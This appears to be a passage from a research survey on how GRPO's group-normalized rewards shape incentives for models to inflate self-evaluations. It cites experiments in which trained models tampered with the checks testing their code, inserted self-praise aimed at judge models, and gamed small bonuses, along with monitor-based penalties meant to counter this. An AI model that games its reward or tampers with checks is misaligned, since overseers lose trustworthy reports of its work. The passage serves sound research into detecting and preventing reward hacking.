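| 1% or 99% | 0.0009 | 0.0035 | 0.026 | 0.099 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.0042 | 0.017 | 0.117 | 0.218 |
| 50% | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.464 | 0.500 |

Part of the difference between subtraction and division is only scale, since a higher learning rate would also multiply a whole column, but changing the learning rate can't reproduce the effect of $d$. With subtraction, a lie of 0.1 gets a quarter of the pressure that a lie of 0.4 gets, and with division they get the same. Under division, a policy that drifts upward in small steps therefore gets the full pressure at each step, as long as the honest grades are nearly equal.

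Division also increases the pressure to inflate when inflation is rare, relative to when it is common, but much less in small groups. In very large groups, the pressure when 1 percent of grades are inflated is a fifth of the pressure at 50 percent, compared with a twenty-fifth under subtraction. In groups of 8, the ratio is about an eighteenth, because at 1 percent inflation, 92 percent of groups contain no inflated grade and so produce no pressure. In groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, the pressure at 1 percent is about 0.067, or two thirds of its value in very large groups.

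Variation in the honest grades weakens the effect further. If they have a standard deviation $s$ and inflation is unrelated to quality, the large-group pressure under division is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,d}{\sqrt{s^2 + p(1-p)\,d^2}}$$

With $s = 0.2$, a lie of 0.1 and a share of 5 percent, this is 0.024 instead of 0.218. The size of the lie matters again because honest variation now makes up most of the spread.

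### Where the updates lead

Division changes how fast inflation spreads, but not the policy that training favours. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with large groups and rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a rewarded answer. Without the division it maximizes $p$ itself. Both functions increase with $p$, so for a single question the best policy under either one puts all its probability on rewarded answers. If the rewarded answer is a perfect self-grade, both objectives favour giving one every time. Davis and Recht also find that a larger $\epsilon$ in the denominator moves GRPO's objective closer to $p$.

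With many prompts, dividing affects which ones change first. Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO weights an improvement on a prompt by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ relative to training on plain $p$, the model's success rate on that prompt. The weight is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and about 4.6 when it succeeds 5 or 95 percent of the time. They also simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable probability of success, in groups of 8. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts with the lowest initial success rates reached an average success rate of 0.99 with division and 0.88 without it.

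That simulation works the same way whatever counts as success. If success means awarding the top grade, the lowest quarter consists of the prompts on which the model inflated least, and these would catch up faster under division.

Vojnovic and Yun show that with a group of two, GRPO maximizes the probability that a new output beats an old one, minus the probability that it loses. This matches Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on pairwise preferences. Inflating an output's self-evaluation helps only if it moves that output ahead of the other, which changes its advantage from −1 to +1.

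In very large groups, the reward part of the objective becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[r]}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ is the spread of the old policy's rewards. The numerator is the gain in average reward, which is what absolute reward also favours. If the reward is the self-grade, then for each prompt the new policy does best by raising its average grade as far as possible. The denominator only sets how much that gain counts.

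### The penalty on drift

Many versions of GRPO also subtract a penalty equal to a constant $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. If the starting model rarely inflates, the penalty should limit inflation.

Vojnovic and Yun calculate where the reward and the penalty balance. In very large groups, any output $o$ that the final policy still produces satisfies

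$$\left(1 - \frac{r(o) - \mathbb{E}[r]}{\beta\,\sigma}\right)\pi(o) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(o)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the final policy, and $\sigma$ is the spread of rewards under the final policy. Dividing by $\sigma$ has the same effect as replacing $\beta$ with $\beta\sigma$. As the policy settles on one grade, $\sigma$ shrinks, so the penalty weakens.

Suppose the model can give only an honest grade or an inflated one. With division and very large groups, the inflated grade ends up with a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, however small the difference between the grades. Vojnovic and Yun mention 0.04 as a default value for $\beta$ in a widely used software library, which makes this bound 99.8 percent. In groups of two, the bound is $1-\beta$, or 96 percent.

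Repeating the calculation without division gives a different picture. Take $\beta = 0.04$ and a starting model that inflates 1 percent of the time.

| Size of the lie | Final share that inflates, mean subtraction | Final share that inflates, division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 90% | 99.8% |
| 0.10 | 61% | 99.8% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 99.8% |

With mean subtraction, the penalty for drift almost stops the smallest lie, because the gain from that lie is too small to offset the penalty. Division raises the gain enough that the penalty stops none of the lies, so in this respect GRPO strengthens the incentive to inflate. The calculation ignores the limit on how far probabilities can move in one round, but that limit affects how fast training moves more than where it settles.

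The penalty weakens because the program divides only the reward. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study a related problem, in which training on a model's own majority answers makes it give the same answer every time. They add a term that keeps the answers varied, and prove for a simplified model that dividing both the reward and this term by the same spread leaves the balance points unchanged. Dividing only the reward moves them. In their calculations, a bonus for rare answers had to be two to three times as large to prevent this collapse when they added it after the division instead of before.

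### At the ceiling

When all the grades in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the reward has no effect on the policy. This is true whether every grade is 0.6 or every grade is 1, but a single grade that differs from the rest has a different effect in each case.

When every summary in a group has the same grade, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, whether the grades are honest or inflated, but the policy is stable only when the grades are all 1. If seven summaries have an honest 0.6 and one has 0.7, the 0.7 gets an advantage of 2.65 and becomes more common, so a policy that grades everything 0.6 moves away from that level as soon as it samples a higher grade. If seven summaries have 1 and one has an honest 0.6, the 0.6 gets −2.65 and becomes less common, so a policy that grades everything 1 returns to that level after sampling a lower grade.

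With mean subtraction, the incentive to inflate weakens as grades near the ceiling and the differences between them shrink. A grade of 1.00 gets a much smaller advantage when the other grades in its group are all 0.98 than when they are all 0.50. With division, the advantage is the same in both cases, and the incentive disappears only when the grades in a group are identical, or so close that $\epsilon$ makes up most of the denominator.

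Groups with identical grades also become more common as inflation spreads. The chance that all $G$ outputs inflate or none do is $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which for a group of 8 is 66 percent when 95 percent of outputs inflate and 92 percent when 99 percent do. Programs typically skip such groups, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). If the program keeps them and uses a drift penalty, only the penalty still acts on the policy, according to *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026). The penalty pulls the model slightly back towards its starting behaviour, and a few honest grades reappear. The next update that compares them with inflated ones makes them rarer again, which is why the balance above is 99.8 percent and not 100. Without a penalty, inflation stops growing because a grade can't exceed 1, but nothing reverses it.

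The information about the task disappears at the same time. While grades still vary with quality, a good summary tends to get a higher advantage than a bad one, so the model can learn something about writing. Once every summary has a grade of 1, they all get an advantage of zero, regardless of quality.

In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this problem in which the high scores were accurate. They trained models on maths problems that the models already solved in all eight attempts. Ordinary GRPO raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score over eight benchmarks only from 28.2 to 28.9. They then had the model write deliberately wrong solutions and put two of them into each group, so that the correct answers scored above the group average. With this change, the model's average benchmark score rose to 31.5.

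The same remedy would reinforce inflation if the model's self-grades were the rewards. In Yang and colleagues' training, a checker set the rewards, so the low-reward samples were wrong. With self-grades, a low reward means only that the model gave itself a low grade, so adding low-reward samples to a saturated group would teach it to avoid low grades.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, would have a similar effect. It discards groups whose outputs all get the same mark and samples new ones until it has enough mixed groups. With self-grades as the reward, it would keep only the few groups that still contain an honest grade and train the model away from that grade. When 99 percent of outputs inflate, about 1 in 13 groups of eight outputs would be kept.

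### Ranks

A rank scheme ignores the size of the gaps between grades, so it limits how much an extreme grade can raise a summary's advantage. The five summaries from earlier have grades of 0.90, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30, and their advantages run from 2 for the highest grade to −2 for the lowest. Inflating the 0.50 grade to 0.91 moves that summary to the top and raises its advantage from 0 to 2. Inflating the grade to 1.00 raises the advantage no further.

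Under ranking, however, a small amount of inflation can produce a large gain. Raising the self-evaluation of the summary graded 0.45 to 0.51 moves it past one rival and increases its advantage by 1. The same inflation increases the advantage by only 0.23 under GRPO and by 0.05 under mean subtraction. Raising the self-evaluation only to 0.49 would not change the summary's rank, so ranking would give no gain.

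| Change in one summary's grade | Gain, mean subtraction | Gain, GRPO | Gain, ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.45 to 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 0.30 to 1.00 | 0.56 | 2.66 | 4 |

A higher claim never lowers an agent's rank, so an agent that doesn't know the other grades does best by claiming 1. If it knew them, it could claim just enough to pass the next grade above its own. Claiming 1 is therefore still weakly dominant, meaning that no other grade does better, though some may do equally well.

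Choi and colleagues deliberately amplify small differences in rank, which makes sense when an outside model produces the scores. With self-grades, a small difference in rank may only reflect slightly more generous grading. Their scheme also makes updates larger overall. In a group of 8, the average squared advantage is about 1.7, compared with 1 under GRPO.

Ranking preserves the comparison between honest outputs better than division does. If the worst of the five summaries claims 1.00, each of the others drops by one rank, but the gaps between them stay the same. Under GRPO, one greatly inflated score can shrink those gaps almost to zero.

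The honest summaries still lose credit in an inflated group, though, because their grades rank lower, even when the work behind them is good. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes the same problem for correct answers, which can get a negative advantage simply because they rank lower in a strong group.

When every output gets a perfect grade, the result of ranking depends on how the program handles ties. If tied outputs share the average of their ranks, all the advantages are zero, as under GRPO. If the program breaks ties arbitrarily, one output gets an advantage of 2 and another gets −2. The updates then push the model in random directions and contain no information about the task.

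Other programs take the ranks from a judge. In *ArenaFlow* (2026), answers compete in a knockout tournament. The program converts each answer's rank into a reward between 0 and 1 and then standardizes the rewards within the group. If eight answers have eight different ranks, the winner always gets an advantage of about 1.53 and the last answer about −1.53. A model can't gain there by writing down a higher number. It gains only if its claims change the judge's decisions. A claim that narrowly wins a comparison earns as much as a far better answer would.

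## What models trained on group-normalized reward do when the measure can be gamed

In one coding experiment, a model trained with GRPO quickly found a flaw in its measure. Researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, an open model, on 992 programming problems of medium or high difficulty, sampling 16 solutions for each problem. A correct solution earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned 0.5. The flaw was that a solution could interfere with the check meant to test it. The prompt didn't mention this.

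Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in only 0.09 percent of its solutions. At that rate, a batch of 256 solutions contains an attempt about once every four steps. But if one tampered solution passes and the other 15 in its group fail, GRPO gives it an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$, as much as it would give a lone correct solution. Tampering rose sharply after about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. By the end, about 79 percent of the model's solutions to new problems passed only because of the loophole, and another 14 percent were correct but also tampered with the check. A model trained without the loophole almost never did either.

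Even a model that could have solved a hard problem has a reason to tamper, because an honest solution may fail while a tampered one is sure to pass. This makes the 14 percent less surprising.

### Penalizing tampering and screening it out

The researchers compared two ways of using a monitor that flags tampering. A penalty lowers a flagged solution's reward, while screening leaves the solution out of the update. They ran each combination three times.

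| Monitor | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | About 0% tampering | 0.9% tampering |
| Probe reading the model's internal activity, about 80% accurate | 0% tampering | One run learned to tamper |
| Another language model, about 50% accurate | Still gave some protection | Two of three runs learned to tamper |

Screening stopped the updates from reinforcing wrong solutions that involved tampering, but it left in correct solutions that also involved tampering. Tampering attempts therefore kept increasing even with a perfect monitor.

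The penalty had its own weakness, because rewards are compared within the group. In one run, the monitor was right 90 percent of the time. A tampered solution earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it, the same as an honest failure, and 3.5 if the monitor missed it. Tampering therefore earned 0.8 on average, more than honest failure, so the updates still reinforced it. The researchers calculated that a larger penalty, with caught solutions earning −0.5, would lower the average to −0.10. A penalty has to bring the average reward for tampering below what honest attempts in the group earn, and on hard problems those attempts are mostly failures that earn very little.

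The less accurate probe did better than this 90 percent monitor, whose runs averaged 15 percent tampering. The probe may have detected something that precedes tampering, but three runs per condition are too few to be sure. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which describes the exploit as acceptable in the training prompts, in the hope that the model won't carry the habit over to ordinary prompts. Some runs ended with little tampering and others with a lot, and the prompt that protected best against tampering also hurt coding performance most.

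Every condition used GRPO, so the experiment shows that tampering can persist under group normalization, but not whether it would have spread faster or slower under absolute reward.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) has the same limit. It describes GRPO runs that used groups of eight answers and a checker that accepted some wrong ones. Each run sampled only 320 answers, but the share the checker accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. This pattern held in all five repetitions. The checker already accepted many of the starting model's wrong answers, so this model, unlike the coding model, didn't have to find the flaw first.

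### Praise written for the judge

During training, *Qwen-AgentWorld* overstated the quality of its work in text aimed at an outside judge. The model had to predict how a computer environment, such as a terminal or a phone app, would respond to an agent's action. A judge model rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, for a maximum of 25. Training used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits changes in the probability of whole answers instead of single tokens.

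The model learned to put assurances into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to echo key terms from the judge's instructions. Neither made the predictions more accurate. A phrase that raises one of the five ratings by a point adds only one point to the total, but if the predictions in the group would otherwise tie, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the prediction with that phrase the largest advantage possible in a group of that size.

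The developers responded in three ways. They based a tenth of the reward on a program that checks correctness and isn't affected by praise. They told the judge to grade predictable content, such as the output of a fixed command, by exact match, so praise there earned nothing. They also extracted the prediction from the rest of the model's output, so the judge never saw any praise in the model's reasoning. They don't report how often the model praised itself before and after these changes, so it's hard to say how much each one helped.

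The checking program determines part of the reward without the judge, and the other two remedies change how the judge scores or the input it receives. None of the three relies on the comparison with other predictions, which had not stopped the self-praise from spreading.

### A small bonus that destroyed the agent

In theory, the division step in group normalization means that a bonus with a tiny weight can take over training when every attempt in a group earns the same task reward. Wang tested this on agents that play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. An agent earned 10 points for completing a task and nothing for failing, plus a bonus whenever its predictions of the next observation improved. The bonus had a weight of 0.1 and could add at most 0.1 points per attempt, 1% of the reward for success.

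A 4-billion-parameter agent ended training with a success rate of 49.5 percent without the bonus and 1.0 percent with it. With the bonus, the agent's predictions were perfectly accurate by the end of training, but it used all 50 allowed steps without completing the task. A smaller agent that collapsed had become good at predicting the world by staying where nothing happened. It visited an average of 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93 percent of the time.

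Cutting the weight to 0.01 didn't help. Advantages in failed groups reached about ±7 at both weights. They could get that large because the program compared up to 200 individual steps at a time, and the largest possible advantage grows with the number of steps compared.

When Wang kept the bonus and the group average but removed the division, the success rate was 51.6 percent. The same rule without the bonus gave 52.6 percent, so the bonus no longer hurt performance, but it didn't help either. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, removing the division raised the success rate from 1.0 to 59.4 percent.

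Wang also gave the bonus to agents trained with other methods. The table shows their success rates in ALFWorld.

| Method | What it does with the reward | With bonus | Without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Subtracts the group mean, divides by the group's spread | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| GiGPO | Adds finer groups, divides by their spread | 0.0% | not run |
| GRPO without division | Subtracts the group mean | 51.6% | 52.6% |
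| RLOO | Subtracts the average of the others | 40.6% | 44.8% |
| REINFORCE++ | Divides by the spread of the whole batch | 48.4% | 55.2% |
| PPO | Subtracts a second network's prediction | 37.5% | not run |

Most rows come from single runs, so gaps of a few points could easily be noise. The collapses are far too large to be noise, and they happened only in the two methods that divide by the spread within a group. PPO, which is the closest of these methods to absolute reward because it doesn't compare outputs within a group, didn't collapse. Neither did the two methods that only subtract a group average. Comparing outputs within a group therefore didn't cause the collapse by itself, but it also gave no visible protection that PPO lacked.

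Removing the division works only as prevention. When Wang removed it 70 steps after an agent's first score of zero, the agent failed every test over the next 50 steps because it no longer made any successful attempts for the updates to reinforce.

This kind of lock-in also requires that the agent can influence the bonus. When the bonus was random but varied by the same amount, the noise interfered with learning and success fell to 23.4 percent, but the agent never got stuck at zero.

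### A bonus for reported confidence

One of Wang's runs, using ordinary GRPO with division, rewarded self-evaluation directly by adding the agent's reported confidence to the task reward as a bonus. Confidence reached its maximum almost at once. After that, every report was the same, so the bonus no longer created differences within a group and stopped influencing the updates.

During training, the agent with a bonus matched the 49.5 percent success rate of the agent without one. In a longer test of 140 games, it succeeded 38.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.9 percent for the agent without a bonus, a difference that could be due to chance. Group normalization did not prevent the inflation, but the inflation did little or no harm to task performance.

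The result may depend on how easy it is to report full confidence. The agent could max out the confidence bonus immediately without changing how it played. The prediction bonus kept varying for much longer, and the agent could only raise it by changing its behaviour in the game. A self-evaluation that improves slowly, for instance because the model must learn to persuade a judge, would be more like the prediction bonus.

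### Phantom advantages among wrong answers

Yu produced a similar collapse with a length penalty. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, answered school maths questions in groups of five. A correct answer earned 1 point, and every answer lost up to 0.3 points for length. When all five answers are wrong, division gives the shortest a full-sized advantage, which Yu calls a phantom advantage because it does not reflect correctness.

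With the division, accuracy fell over 40 training steps from about 0.72 to an average of 0.08 across four runs, and answers shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens. Without it, accuracy ended at 0.718 and answers stayed above 150 tokens. On harder maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to zero with division but rose from 0.512 to 0.675 without it. These last comparisons rest on one run each, though the effect is very large in both.

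Discarding groups by correctness also avoided the collapse. DAPO normally discards a group of five wrong answers because they all get the same mark. But the software lets developers choose which number to compare. If they choose the final reward, the length penalty gives the wrong answers different rewards, so the group stays in. In Yu's main experiment, discarding groups by correctness gave an accuracy of 0.754, compared with 0.040 for discarding them by final reward.

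A small bonus for self-grades carries the same danger. When every attempt in a group fails, a filter based only on the outside checker's verdict would discard the group, but one based on total reward would keep it just because the model gave the attempts different grades.

The effect also depends on what the extra term rewards. When Yu reversed the penalty so that the longest wrong answer scored best, accuracy ended at 0.736, and a bonus for correctly formatted wrong answers was just as harmless. A model can pad or format an answer without losing the solution, but it can't cut the answer to three tokens and still solve the problem. An inflated self-grade is closer to padding, since writing a high grade doesn't stop a model from doing good work, which could be why Wang's confident agent kept completing tasks. Africa and Ting's Selfgrade condition, by contrast, left no reward for correct work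 to keep the summaries good.

### Adding a term or multiplying by it

Both collapses involved a term that developers add to the task reward. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared adding with multiplying. Their concern was length inflation, the tendency of models to write longer and longer answers during reinforcement learning without getting proportionally better. Let $R$ be the task reward and $S$ a score that falls as an answer gets longer. The two ways of combining them are

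$$R + \lambda S \qquad \text{and} \qquad R \cdot S, \quad \text{with } S = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the two versions.

If the length term is added to the correctness reward, a short wrong answer scores higher than a long one, so the model can gain by being brief without solving anything. Multiplying the two gives every wrong answer zero, while shorter correct answers still score higher. At the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.33$, a correct answer of average length earns about 0.75 and one twice as long earns about 0.60.

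Li and colleagues tried several strengths of the additive penalty under group normalization. At every strength, the answers quickly got shorter and the task reward fell. When they multiplied instead of adding, the task reward kept rising. On AIME 2024, a competition maths exam, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO got 57.1 percent of the problems right, using about 11,100 tokens per answer. With the multiplied reward, it got 60.1 percent right, using about 7,900.

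For self-evaluation, the analogous change is to multiply an outside checker's score by the self-grade instead of adding the two. A worthless summary with a perfect self-grade would then get no reward, but inflating the grade would still raise the reward whenever the checker's score is above zero. Suppose the checker gives all eight summaries in a group 0.6, and the model grades seven of them 0.6 and the eighth 1. The products are 0.36 and 0.60, and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the eighth summary the same advantage as before, 2.65. Multiplication prevents inflation from being rewarded in groups where every summary fails completely, but not in groups where the summaries are equally good. Li and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when every answer in a group received the maximum task reward, and they discard those groups.

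### Bounding the reward and comparing it with a reference

The collapses above show harm from one kind of normalization. Preference as Reward (PAR) is the best-documented case where comparison seems to help. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, designed it for training on a reward model, a network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Models trained on such a network's scores often find answers that it overrates. PAR compares each answer's score $r$ with the scores of $M$ reference answers, which the model from before this stage of training wrote for the same prompt:

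$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\!\left(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the difference between an answer's score and the reference score to a value between 0 and 1, and it flattens out at both ends. If the two scores are equal, raising the answer's score by 0.1 raises the reward by about 0.025. If the answer is already 4 points ahead, the same increase adds only about 0.0017. An exploit that raises an already high score therefore adds almost no reward.

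Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO under PAR and several other rewards. A separate model compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of prompts, with an adjustment for length. A model unchanged by training would win 50 percent of the time.

| Reward | Fixed upper limit | Compared with reference answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | No | No | 0.1% |
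| Minus running mean, divided by running spread | No | No | 0.03% |
| Clipped to a band around the running mean | No, the band moves | No | 0.0% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | Yes | No | 67.0% |
| Logarithm of $\sigma$, relative to a high reference score | Yes | Yes | 47.6% |
| PAR | Yes | Yes | 70.8% |

Most of PAR's benefit came from limiting the reward. Rescaling the reward to a range from 0 to 1, without reference answers, recovered nearly all of that benefit. Capping the raw reward at 5 also reduced gaming. Comparing each score with the running average of earlier scores, with no fixed limit, failed completely, much as the moving average failed to stop inflation in Africa and Ting's experiment.

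Comparison with reference answers still helped. When Fu and colleagues applied $\sigma$ to the raw score without subtracting a reference score, the results were much worse than with even one reference answer. Subtracting the reference score puts the model on the steep part of the curve at the start, where it learns fastest, and the curve flattens as the model's scores rise above the reference. PAR's win rate also held up in a second pass through the data, while that of the rescaled reward fell. But no run subtracted the reference score without applying $\sigma$, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of comparison.

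PAR also differs from GRPO in that it compares the model's answers with reference answers that never change. If the model learns to inflate its answers, it keeps its lead over the references, and only the flattening of the curve reduces what it can gain by inflating them further.

### PAR inside GRPO

PAR helped less when Fu and colleagues combined it with GRPO. They trained four models on another set of human preferences and measured how often a judge preferred each trained model's answers to its starting model's. With Llama-3.1-8B and the raw score, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52. With PAR, the win rate fell only to about 0.62. On Gemma2-2B, both rewards were stable, and on Qwen3-4B, the raw score finished slightly ahead, with a win rate of 0.84 against PAR's 0.81.

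Fu and colleagues suggest that much of PAR's benefit comes from stabilizing PPO's second network, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's division by the spread of scores in a group offers another explanation. When those scores are close together, PAR's curve is almost a straight line across them. Flattening the curve then shrinks all the differences by about the same factor, and dividing by the spread restores them. GRPO can thus undo the flattening that leaves little reward to gain from a late exploit under PAR.

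Li and colleagues found more direct evidence that a bounded comparison doesn't prevent gaming under GRPO. In their chat experiments, the reward was $\sigma$ applied to the difference from a reference answer, as in PAR. Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user requests, still grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on average. Its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6, so the longer answers were better, or at least the benchmark's judge rated them higher. When Li and colleagues multiplied the reward by their length score, the model reached 92.8 with 1,178 tokens, so the gain didn't require longer answers. The smaller Qwen3-4B's score on AlpacaEval fell from 40.1 to 33.9 under plain GRPO, while its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens.

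### The same raw score under PPO and GRPO

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-9B on the raw reward score with both PPO and GRPO, at the same learning rate and for the same share of the data. This rough comparison is the best evidence here that group-relative reward might reduce gaming. Under PPO, the reward rose while quality fell, and then both collapsed, with the win rate reaching zero. Under GRPO, the model showed only mild gaming late in training.

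For Llama-3.1-8B, PPO also collapsed, while GRPO declined more gradually to 0.52. But the model showed no clear gaming under A2C, a simpler method that, like PPO, uses a second network and no groups. If comparison within a group protected the model, A2C should have done worse than GRPO.

A more likely reason for the difference between PPO and GRPO is PPO's second network. It has trouble predicting very high rewards, and its errors distort the updates. The PPO program also standardized its advantages across each batch, so its reward wasn't purely absolute. A fair test would leave the second network out of both conditions and vary only whether the baseline comes from the group.

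### Pairwise rewards

A pairwise reward depends on which of two outputs is judged better, rather than on a separate score for each. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a paper on generating videos of unusual driving scenes, compared the two kinds of reward by training on five scenes with each and keeping all other settings the same. Separate scores gave limited improvement and sometimes led to visual artifacts that exploited the scorer. Pairwise judgments produced vehicles with more convincing shapes, textures and lighting.

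These results come from inspection by eye, so there is no figure for how much gaming fell. The pairwise scorer was also better than the separate scorer at predicting preferences on new examples, so the improvement could come from a more accurate scorer as much as from comparison itself.

*ReinDriveGen* attributes the artifacts to tiny differences between separately assigned scores, which normalization enlarges into misleading updates. Yu credits this observation to Pref-GRPO, a 2025 method for training image generators on pairwise preferences. In this account, pairwise rewards help because they fix a problem caused by GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. GRPO's normalization makes the separate scores relative too, so the test in *ReinDriveGen* compares two kinds of relative reward and doesn't show whether either is safer than absolute reward.

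Comparing outputs in pairs doesn't necessarily change the incentive at all. *Range-GRPO* (2026) gives each output a range of plausible rewards and takes the difference between every pair of outputs. It then multiplies each difference by

$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{\lambda}{h_i + h_j + \lambda}$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ measure how wide the two ranges are and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. Uncertain comparisons therefore count for less. If every range shrinks to a single number, all the weights equal 1 and the method reduces exactly to mean subtraction. Someone who inflates a grade under that rule gains just as much whether the program subtracts an average or compares every pair.

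The weighting could help against inflation if inflated rewards also had wider ranges. With $\lambda = 0.1$, two outputs with $h = 0.2$ get a weight of 0.2, so a lead of 0.4 counts as only 0.08. But a self-grade without a range would count in full unless an outside source estimated how unreliable it was.

Evidence on training reward models on pairs is also mixed. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes that pairwise training improved accuracy in maths reasoning and in ranking speech quality, but neither approach was consistently better in earlier experiments on Atari games. These results concern how well models learn from the reward, not how easily they can game it.

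*Qwen-AgentWorld* also tried a pairwise reward. The judge saw the environment's real response and chose which was closer to it, the current model's prediction or the starting model's. Training progressed slowly. Each judgment gave only a win or a loss, and the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible. *Qwen-AgentWorld* went back to scoring each prediction on the five criteria, even though the model had learned to raise that reward by praising itself.

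## Honest confidence reports when scores are relative

Subtracting a group average from the reward doesn't change an agent's incentives. The agent still gains by inflating a self-grade that nobody checks, and it still does best by being honest when its stated probability is scored against the outcome. Other ways of comparing scores, including GRPO's division by the spread of the group's scores, give agents a reason to exaggerate that they wouldn't have under absolute reward.

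Much training doesn't score confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward for correct answers alone is the same however sure the model is, so it doesn't discourage confident errors. The standard remedy is to reward the model's stated probability with a proper scoring rule.

### What a dishonest probability costs

The rule from earlier that pays $1-(p-o)^2$ is called the quadratic score and goes back to a 1950 paper by Brier. If the forecaster's true belief is $q$, the expected score is

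$$q\left[1-(1-p)^2\right] + (1-q)\left[1-p^2\right] = 1 - q(1-q) - (p-q)^2$$

The report $p$ appears only in the last term, which is zero when $p=q$. Any other report lowers the expected score by the square of the misstatement. In the earlier example, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.6 lowered it by 0.09, but reporting 0.65 would lower it by only 0.0025. Small exaggerations therefore carry almost no penalty, and even a modest bonus for beating someone else can outweigh it.

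The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A report of 0.9 scores about −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. This rule penalizes confident errors more heavily, and the penalty grows without limit as the wrong report approaches certainty.

### Subtracting the other forecasters' scores

Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, pay each forecaster the difference between their own score and the average score of the others:

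$$\text{payment}_i = S(p_i, o) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} S(p_j, o)$$

This rule applies the leave-one-out baseline to proper scores. The payments sum to zero, so the forecasters pay one another and the organizer needs no budget. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* describes the rule as proper and self-financing.

Suppose Ann believes that an event has a probability of 0.8, Ben reports 0.9, and Ann's reward is her score minus Ben's. If she reports 0.8 and the event happens, she scores 0.96 and Ben scores 0.99, so her reward is −0.03. If it doesn't happen, she scores 0.36 and he scores 0.19, so her reward is 0.17. By her own beliefs, her expected reward is $0.8 \times (-0.03) + 0.2 \times 0.17 = 0.01$. If she reports 0.95 instead, her expected reward is −0.0125. Exaggerating lowers it by 0.0225, or $0.15^2$, exactly as much as it would under absolute reward.

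Ann's report can't change Ben's score, so subtracting his score from hers doesn't change which report is best for her. This is true even if she thinks Ben knows more than she does. She then believes his score is related to the outcome, but she expects the same score from him whatever she reports. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) extends Kilgour and Gerchak's result to this case.

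### A prize for the best score

Now suppose that only the higher scorer wins a prize. If Ann honestly reports 0.8 against Ben's 0.9, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. If she reports anything above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has a probability of 0.8. Exaggerating lowers her expected score but quadruples her chance of the prize.

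Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about beating a rival. Such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. This can make people with well-calibrated beliefs look overconfident, although a reader who knows about the incentive can correct for it.

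When scores are relative, a forecaster who doesn't know which outcome is likelier can still do best by claiming certainty. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, analyse a contest over one event whose probability is either $p$ or $1-p$, where only one of the two forecasters knows which. Suppose $p = 0.3$. If both are honest, the uninformed forecaster says 0.5 and wins 30 percent of the time. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, the informed forecaster reports the likelier outcome as certain, while the uninformed one picks 0 or 1 at random and wins 40 percent of the time.

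In these contests, everyone predicts the same event. Agents that rate their own answers are each predicting whether their own answer is right, but a prize still distorts their reports. Suppose two agents each have a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of each other, and both report 60 percent. Each wins half the time, counting a tie as half a win. If one reports 61 percent instead, it outscores the other exactly when its own answer is right, so it wins 60 percent of the time.

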